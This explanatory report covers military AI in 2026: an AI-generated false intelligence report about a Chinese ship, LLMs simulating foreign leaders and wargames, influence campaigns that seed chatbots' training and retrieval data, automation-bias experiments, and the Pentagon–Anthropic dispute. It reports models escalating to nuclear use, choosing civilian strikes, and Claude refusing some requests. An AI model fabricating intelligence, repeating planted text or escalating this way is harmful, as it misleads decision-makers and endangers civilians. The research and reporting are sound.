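American investigators reached a preliminary finding of US responsibility in March. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the Pentagon then opened a formal investigation. Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Central Command to lead it. The general's team submitted its report in April, and in May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end". President Donald Trump continued to express doubt, saying in June, "I don't think it was us", and telling Fox News in July that it might never be possible to say what happened.

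A separate review might have explained more about the intelligence failure. CNN reported in July that within a week of the strike the military had finished the first two phases of its damage assessment, which confirmed US responsibility. In the third phase, the DIA would normally examine all the available information to establish what had gone wrong. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a summary of the CNN report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says the Pentagon had not authorised that phase. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also relays CNN's account, describes the review as delayed.

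By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the investigation report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials had not made a final decision on the date. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline may have little effect while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

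## Language models that report on or play the adversary

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and had come from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

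A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Armed forces and intelligence services use these models to report on opponents. They also have the models play opponents, either by answering as a foreign leader or by choosing a state's moves in a wargame. In both uses, the language model serves as an adversary model that is unusually hard to correct. An analyst can find and change a mistaken database entry, but nobody can look up what a language model has learned about a country, because no single part of the model holds that information.

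### The false report about a Chinese ship

The Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays details from CNN's sources. The information about the ship's cargo manifest came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. A special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst didn't catch the mistake and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.

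The second step, putting the claim in the standard format, may have mattered as much as the first, because it made a chatbot's answer look like the work of someone who had checked the sources. Officials treated it that way. The KGB's London station had caused similar confusion in 1984, when it cabled a British newspaper story to Moscow as strategically important.

Four sources told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it and that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that AI had helped to produce it. They also found the error about the cargo, and then called off the operation.

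One source said the report "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* makes the safer claim that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. CNN's sources described preparations for a boarding, although Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes a near attack.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The Maritime Executive calls the claim a hallucination, the usual term for something a language model makes up. The chatbot may instead have misread a real intercept or repeated a false statement from a website, and each fault would need a different remedy.

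Such cargoes are so rare that even a chatbot with a low false alarm rate could be wrong most of the times it reported one. The claim therefore needed a second source. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common standard for checking AI output.

### How a language model comes to represent an opponent

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text:

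probability of a text = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × P(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) × …

Here *w*₁ is the first word, and P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) is the probability of the second word given the first. Training adjusts the model to give the text in its training data a high probability. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. If someone asks how Iran would respond to a blockade, the model produces a likely continuation of the question. That continuation depends on what people have written about Iran, not on a count of how often Iran has responded in each way.

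The prompt can also include a role, such as "You are the president of Iran", and documents that the software retrieves from a database or the web. The training text, the role and the retrieved documents can each be old, one-sided or deliberately false.

A language model's training text stops at a certain date. If it ends in May and a president loses power in June, the model will still treat him as head of state unless it is given newer information. The text is also uneven. Secretive governments publish little about how they make decisions, so much of the available text about them is official propaganda or outsiders' guesses. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play out nuclear crises and found that they readily used tactical nuclear weapons. One explanation he suggests is that Cold War writing on strategy often treated such weapons as usable.

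The language a model works in can also change its answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models through the same game and varied only the language. In the game, two invented countries compete for a resource, and one of them has nuclear weapons. Each round, both choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch that destroys the opponent and wins the game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. An analyst who questions a simulated Japanese leader in English may therefore get a different answer from a colleague who asks in Japanese, and both answers could differ from the real leader's.

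Some groups now write text to influence language models. Cakirtekin (2026), in *Pro-Israel website publishes hundreds of reports to shape responses of AI chatbots*, summarises a Guardian investigation of a website that posed as a think tank and published 124 reports, totalling more than 560,000 words, in nine days in August 2026. Nearly all the headlines resembled questions that people ask chatbots. The Guardian described the site as part of a campaign funded by the Israeli government. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, thinks the more important aim may be to get the reports into training data, since a model that repeats a claim from its training cites no source. On a larger scale, the Russia-backed network Portal Kombat published over 3.6 million stories in 2024, according to figures cited in *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* by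 the former CIA officer Anthony Vinci.

A role prompt reflects its writer's view of the opponent. Payne's prompts described the leader of one of his two fictional states as unpredictable. When Google's Gemini played that leader, it produced lines such as "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Payne attributes this largely to Gemini itself, which presented unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Claude and none for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The models seem to differ, but the idea was already in the prompt, so the game is poor evidence of how a real leader of that type would behave.

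Retrieved documents can give a model current information, and a user can at least inspect them, but they also give an adversary a quick way to feed it false information. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about a US Senate candidate in October 2026.

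Tests of how often this happens give mixed results. In June 2025, NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, asked 11 chatbots about false claims in the news. About 28% of the 330 answers repeated false information, and 60% refuted it. The most widely repeated falsehood was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran. This claim involved the same two countries and the same kind of secret delivery as the later report about the ship, but no known evidence connects the two.

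NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) had more encouraging results than the earlier test. It used 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. Chatbots refuted the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and did better than ordinary search engines. The two tests used different questions and products, so comparing their figures does not show whether chatbots improved. Both also used falsehoods that fact-checkers had already examined, but there is unlikely to be a published fact-check on an obscure ship that an intelligence analyst asks about.

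### The CIA's chatbots of foreign leaders

*CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (The New York Times, January 2025) reported that the CIA had developed a tool that let analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. CIA teams have long used public information and material from spies to write profiles that help predict leaders' behaviour, and the chatbot now helps with that work. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had put it into use. The article includes no test of whether the virtual leaders' answers match what the real leaders do.

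Such a tool could be useful for rehearsing a negotiation or finding an argument that an analyst had overlooked. There is less reason to trust its predictions, because although a chatbot can learn a leader's style from hundreds of speeches, leaders give speeches to influence an audience and leave much less text about their private reasons. A written profile can also include a warning that a claim depends on a single informant, which a chatbot replying in the leader's confident voice is likely to omit.

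### Wargames with models as states

Researchers have tested simulated states more openly than simulated leaders. In the best-known early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) gave five commercial models control of eight countries for a simulated 14 days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the set-up. Each game began in peace, with an invasion, or with a cyberattack, and the models chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. Every model escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when escalation would occur.

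Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Payne summarises the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they can be more aggressive. Payne adds that the models could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. This is a serious fault in a simulated adversary, which is meant to behave like a particular opponent.

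Newer studies have tested the successors to those models. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera's method to measure which targets models attack. He tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled six anonymous countries through 14 turns of an air war and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets, such as a port or power station that serves both civilians and the military.

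The scenario was set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, with everything else unchanged. Each model ran ten times in each region, for a total of 90 simulations.

| Result over 30 simulations per model | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 66.7% | about 33% | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
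| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The averages don't show how unevenly the strikes were spread across simulations. LLaMA-3.1's 104 civilian strikes fell in 20 simulations, and Gemini-2.5's 27 fell in five. For both models, simulations with any civilian strikes averaged about five, so the models differed mainly in how many simulations had any. Five runs of Gemini-2.5 would have had about a 40% chance of producing no civilian strikes.

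Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian casualties, which was the average from three real attacks of the same kind. A railway station counted as 30 and a hospital as 210. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test of single decisions could miss some of the harm. These values are useful only for comparing models, since casualties in a real attack depend on factors such as the time of day.

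The study found little evidence of regional bias, and civilian strikes did not differ significantly between regions. However, Gemini-2.5 selected 1.8 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and LLaMA-3.1 about 1.5 times as many in Eastern Europe. With ten simulations per model and region, the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

Half the available actions were strikes, which, as Drinkall acknowledges, may have encouraged aggression. If the models had used all 252 actions in a simulation and chosen them at random, they would have attacked 42 civilian targets. All three therefore usually avoided such targets, though not reliably. The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether officers in the same game would have done better.

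It also measures lawfulness, which is different from realism. A planning assistant should never propose bombing a hospital, but a simulation of an army that bombs hospitals is unrealistic if the simulated army never does.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

Payne ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions.

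At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight concessions. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it, in one game. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme nuclear actions, scored at 950 and 725, and a rule that simulates accidents raised them to 1,000, the score for all-out war. Counting outcomes would therefore overstate how often the models chose all-out war.

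The forecasts are the most relevant part for modeling an adversary. In games without a deadline they were fairly good, and Claude's missed the opponent's real action by an average of 85 points. GPT-5.2 was cautious in these games and lost all four, but with a deadline it escalated sharply and won six of eight. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games only about 3% of the time. However, Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

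GPT-5.2's opponents had come to expect restraint from it. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead and assessed GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. This is concept drift, because GPT-5.2's restraint no longer indicated the same thing once time was running out.

Jensen and colleagues examined single decisions on a much larger scale. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which state the model advised and adding sentences such as a warning that that state's survival was at stake. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for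 ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect a real difference in North Korea's position or a stereotype in the training text, and the study's design cannot distinguish between the two.

Many answers also changed when the researchers repeated the question with the options in a different order. All five answers matched on 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four matched on 67%. An analyst who asks a simulated opponent a question only once may mistake one of several possible answers for a fixed policy.

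### What would validate a simulated opponent

To validate a simulated opponent, researchers could compare its behaviour with four things, which support different conclusions.

| Comparison | What a good result shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | The model acts as those people do in a game | Whether the real opponent acts like them |
| Experts' opinions | The model reproduces professional opinion | Whether that opinion is right |
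| Past decisions | The model's answers match history | Whether it already had the outcome in its training text |
| Future decisions | The model was right before anyone knew the outcome | Whether it would be right in a more serious crisis |

Comparing a model with human players is a sensible minimum test, and it can show whether the model is unusually aggressive. But if American experts play the Chinese government, a model that matches them may still not act as the Chinese government would. The experts also know that nobody will die, so they may choose differently than they would in a real conflict.

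Experts can judge a wider range of situations, but they may share the model's errors because it was trained partly on books and articles by people like them. Experts can also all be wrong, as American analysts may have been in 1984 when they dismissed Soviet fear of war. Expert approval of a benchmark's questions also doesn't show that a model's answers are right. Military officers reviewed some of Jensen and colleagues' scenarios and judged all of those valid, which suggests the questions are realistic, but the benchmark has no correct answers against which to score the models.

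Past decisions have outcomes that a language model's predictions can be checked against, but proper back-testing keeps the outcome from the model, which is impossible if the outcome is in its training text. Suppose a tester describes the situation in October 1962 and asks what the Soviet leader will do about his missiles in Cuba. The training text contains many accounts of the Cuban missile crisis that report Nikita Khrushchev's withdrawal of the missiles, so the model can answer correctly by repeating those accounts.

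A high score can therefore mean very little. If a model answers 90 of 100 historical questions correctly, but recognises 80 of the cases and gets all of those right, it has answered only 10 of the other 20 correctly, which is no better than chance when each question has two possible answers.

Removing names and dates helps, and Jensen and colleagues rewrote their scenarios so that they no longer described particular historical cases. But a naval blockade around an island with newly installed missiles would still be easy to recognise. Even the description of an unfamiliar case can reveal the outcome, because historians tend to select the facts that explain what happened. Testers could change one decisive fact, such as which side has more missiles, and see whether the model still produces the historical answer. That would expose some recitation, but nobody knows what the real leader would have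 done in the altered case. For nuclear use in a crisis between great powers, there is no past case to reproduce, the same gap that the KGB faced with VRYAN.

Testing a model on future decisions avoids the problem of known outcomes, provided that testers store each forecast before the event, as the ViEWS organisers did. Testers also need to count every forecast. Fortune (2024) reports that the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty. Like the ICEWS warning about Paraguay, this success is weak evidence of accuracy without a count of the company's false alarms.

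Running the simulation repeatedly also does not give testers a reliable probability. If the simulated leader backs down in 80 of 100 runs, the 80% measures how consistent the model's answers are, not how likely the real leader is to back down.

Major crises are rare, so most of the evidence would have to come from routine decisions, such as whether a government will expel a diplomat or hold a military exercise. If a simulated leader got 35 of 50 such decisions right, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from 56% to 81%. Predicting that the government will do what it did last time might score just as well.

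A model that predicts routine decisions well might also fail to predict decisions in a crisis. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would launch a large conventional attack on the 19th, but GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign.

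## Human review of machine recommendations

Governments often respond to concern about military AI by promising a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a machine's recommendation before it takes effect. This helps only if the person notices when the recommendation is wrong. Officials who looked more closely at the false report about a Chinese ship stopped the boarding in time, but at Minab a target record that was years out of date passed several rounds of human review.

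### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence, can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on incorrect output, such as a label identifying a school bus as a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an analyst overlooks a tank that the software missed.

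Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot air defence system killed three people. Failures in its automated tracking and in its method of telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles contributed, as did an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported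 that it was descending, so some of them may have misread the display rather than distrusted it.

Aversion to machine recommendations can endanger civilians in targeting too, since a reviewer can dismiss a correct warning that a building may be a school as easily as a correct label on a tank. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

Improving the machine doesn't remove automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of experiments, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and an alert reviewer catches 80 of the errors, leaving 20. A better model is wrong in only 20 cases, but its reviewer has stopped expecting mistakes and catches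 five, leaving 15. The better model makes 80% fewer errors, but only 25% fewer get past the reviewer.

### The nine-country experiment

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment to test how people respond to such advice. It included about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

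Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They first did five practice rounds with immediate feedback and no time limit. They then did ten test rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden.

After each answer, respondents in eight of the nine conditions received a recommendation and could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested and trained. They randomly varied whether the advice was right. Respondents in the ninth condition received no advice and could not change their answers.

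People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge of AI and familiarity with it, rose to 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

The pattern is plausible, but the effect is small. The main statistical model accounts for only about 2% of the variation in whether people switched. The sample also included few real experts, since only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

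Switching is not always a mistake. Respondents got an average of 53% of the practice rounds right, while guessing between two answers would give 50%. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested source.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and Horowitz, now with Laura Resnick Samotin, ran the same experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains future army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the experiment for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

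| Result | Public (702) | Cadets (236) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice, in the summary tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed answer after advice, in the main text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
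| Rejected correct AI advice, as counted in the paper | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The paper reports both pairs of switching rates but does not explain why one pair is about half the other. On both measures, cadets changed their answers less often than the public.

The clearest result is that cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice from the AI. The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The estimates of 18.2% for the public (95% confidence interval 15.0–21.3%) and 8.3% for the cadets (4.4–12.1%) better describe how often people follow the AI when it is wrong. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

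Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as well tested, and in 4.6% when it didn't. The public's rates for well-tested and less-tested advisers were nearly identical. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to the cadets.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked only at advice that contradicted a person's first answer. However, their totals of 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets almost match the number of easier rounds in which people received any AI advice, which should be about 1,560 and 524 based on the study's design. The count therefore seems to include people who were right the first time, received advice that agreed with them and kept their answer.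 If so, it greatly overstates how often people rejected good advice. The researchers also caution that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in them rather than because they distrusted the machine.

The measure of automation bias counts cadets who switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the machine's advice, but not those whose first answer was already wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, a wrong first answer always matched a wrong recommendation. If cadets were right 77% of the time in the easier rounds, as they were during practice, 23 of every 100 wrong recommendations would match the cadet's own mistake, and about eight more would lead a cadet to switch. Human review would then let through about 31 wrong recommendations, of which only about eight would count as automation bias.

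Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment can't establish that. West Point may also select people who are already good at such tasks. The cadets were all at an American academy and 72% were men, whereas the comparison group came from nine countries and 43% were men. The cadets also took the survey three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. They knew more about AI, but that knowledge did not predict errors once the researchers accounted for group membership.

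Respondents had little time, but their setting was much easier than a war. Nobody was shooting at them or demanding more targets, and no one would die if they were wrong. The absence of combat pressure seriously limits the findings, although Kahn and colleagues do not discuss it as a limitation. The Vincennes case suggests that stress can lead trained people to make mistakes they would avoid in a classroom.

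The cadets could also check the advice by looking at the aircraft, whereas an officer who reviews the name of a suspected fighter can't compare the person with a picture of what a fighter looks like. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, because respondents could correct an answer only if they had received advice.

The result is still encouraging because it shows that some future officers will often reject bad advice when they have their own evidence and have already formed a judgement. Kahn and her co-authors recommend testing experienced officers and other ranks next. They also warn that an organisation could cause similar errors by ordering staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, even if no individual is biased.

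### When the model and the reviewer make the same mistake

Suppose a model that checks target records misses 10% of the wrong ones, and a human reviewer also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the share of wrong records that pass both checks is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

If a model misses 100 of 1,000 wrong records and a human reviewer misses ten of those 100, then ten wrong records pass, or 1%. But if the model and the reviewer both rely on the same wrong database entry, the reviewer may miss all 100 records that the model missed, in which case 10% pass.

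In general,

share that pass both checks = *m* × *r*

Here *m* is the model's miss rate, and *r* is the reviewer's miss rate for the errors the model missed. In the table, *m* and the reviewer's overall miss rate both stay at 10%.

| Reviewer's miss rate for errors the model missed | Errors that pass both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

The reviewer is equally good overall in every row, but adds nothing to the model in the last row because the 900 errors the reviewer catches are the same 900 the model flagged. Testing the model and the reviewer separately would give 10% for both and would not show which row applies. To find out, testers would have to give reviewers the errors that the model missed.

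The independence of a check depends mainly on its evidence. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that AI is only as good as the data it can draw on, and that the same is true of people. At Minab, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence, so they may have used other sources even less than they would have without it. A reviewer who compares a database entry with a recent photograph might catch an error that no one could detect from the entry alone.

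### How much time each decision gets

General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command until 2025, said the command had built a system that could attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. A day has 86,400 seconds, so if one person reviewed 1,000 decisions without a break, each would get

86,400 / 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds

More reviewers would increase the time in proportion. The table assumes that they divide the decisions equally and work eight-hour shifts.

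| Reviewers on duty at any time | Total reviewers | Time for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| 5 | 15 | 7 minutes 12 seconds |
| 10 | 30 | 14 minutes 24 seconds |
| 20 | 60 | 28 minutes 48 seconds |
| 42 | 126 | About an hour |

These times would be shorter in practice. Requiring two people to check each target separately would halve the time available for each check. If the staff also rejected half of all candidates, they would have to examine 2,000 to approve 1,000, which would halve the time again. With ten reviewers on duty, each check would then last less than four minutes instead of more than 14.

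The average in Iran over the first 38 days was about 340 targets a day, which would have given a single reviewer just over four minutes for each. This does not show how long anyone actually spent on a target, because staff can prepare much of the work before a war and several specialists may each examine part of a target's file. The roughly 20 seconds reported for Lavender is disputed, and Kahn and colleagues think early accounts of approval in seconds were probably wrong.

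There are military reasons to move quickly, since a missile launcher can drive away or fire while an analyst is checking a photograph. Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor, said AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). The case for speed is weaker when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years.

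Extra review time also has to go into useful checks. If a file wrongly describes a school as a naval facility, a minute looking at a recent satellite image could be more useful than an hour rereading the file.

### What the rules require

The main American policy on human judgement is a 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation.

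The directive concerns weapon systems, so it has limited reach over decision-support software, which recommends targets but does not launch missiles. This is true even if an officer approves nearly everything the software recommends. Pentagon guidelines from 2020 apply similar wording about judgement to AI in general. Lyngaas reports that the law holds commanders responsible for targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they can use AI.

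Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued in March that a Pentagon memo from January had "apparently removed" the directive's requirement, but Lyngaas reported in May that the 2023 directive was still in effect. The memo may have changed the Pentagon's priorities without formally amending the directive.

| Document | What it asks for | Does it cover decision-support systems? | Latest known status |
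|---|---|---|---|
| US directive on autonomy in weapons | Weapons that allow appropriate human judgement | Only to a limited extent | In effect in May 2026 |
| Political Declaration | Training to limit automation bias | Yes | Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by October 2024 |
| UN draft on autonomous weapons | Measures to detect and reduce automation bias | Only to a limited extent | Still a draft in September 2026 |
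| ICRC recommendations | Enough time and information to challenge the output | Yes | Advice to states |

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, American Journal of International Law, 2023). The declaration, which is a political commitment and not legally binding, calls for training so that people who use military AI, or approve its use, understand its limits and can judge its output in context. This applies to officers who use ranked lists of targets as well as those who operate weapons.

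International negotiators have not finished a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's statement to UN talks, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), welcomed the draft's mix of bans and regulations and its emphasis on the role of humans. Separate UN discussions in June 2026 dealt with military AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch's briefing for those discussions, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covers decisions about whom to target and how to weigh expected harm to civilians.

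The ICRC recommends that users of decision-support systems be able to understand and challenge an output, check it against another source and disregard it when necessary. It also wants militaries to preserve time for deliberation, and notes that armed forces already recognise "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. In its view, a commander who relies only on one system's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to meet the legal duty to consider the available information.

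Checking another source addresses the problem of shared errors directly. But neither the ICRC nor the Political Declaration sets a minimum review time or a maximum miss rate, so an armed force can accept their principles without showing that its reviewers catch mistakes.

Some campaigners want firmer limits in American law. In June 2026 the advocacy group ARI told the congressional defence committees, in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), that federal law doesn't clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from killing people without real human control. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) was introduced in the U.S. Senate the same month.

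### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without human involvement. The dispute became public in February 2026, when President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security.

On 27 February Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". OpenAI soon signed a deal that allowed the Pentagon "any lawful use" of its products, a condition the government now demanded. That condition may restrict the military very little, because existing law places few explicit limits on AI in targeting.

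Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts, with different results because the cases involved different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, allowing it to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar contractors from using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

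The Pentagon argued that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the government had evidence of Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also objected that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The D.C. Circuit majority found the Pentagon's fear reasonable and held that the law did not require a hostile motive, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

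Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic argues the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, based on three earlier cases in which it had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

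A commander needs to know that software will work during an operation, and a company may not want its product to choose whom to kill. Both concerns are reasonable, but the dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether a human must take part, not how carefully that person must check. A weapon would still be within Anthropic's limit if an officer approved a target every 86 seconds.

### Whether approval amounts to control

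Hegseth told senators in 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official added that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. This means that an officer can't blame a program for an unlawful attack. The West Point results give the Pentagon's position some support, since they suggest that military users don't simply accept whatever a machine recommends.

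On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, that human approval might not ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The witnesses included Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), cited growing concern about the "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions".

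In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether people reviewed AI output in the Iran war, and at what point. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) describes a September letter in which Democratic lawmakers worried that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still proposing questions for defence officials about AI targeting and civilian protection.

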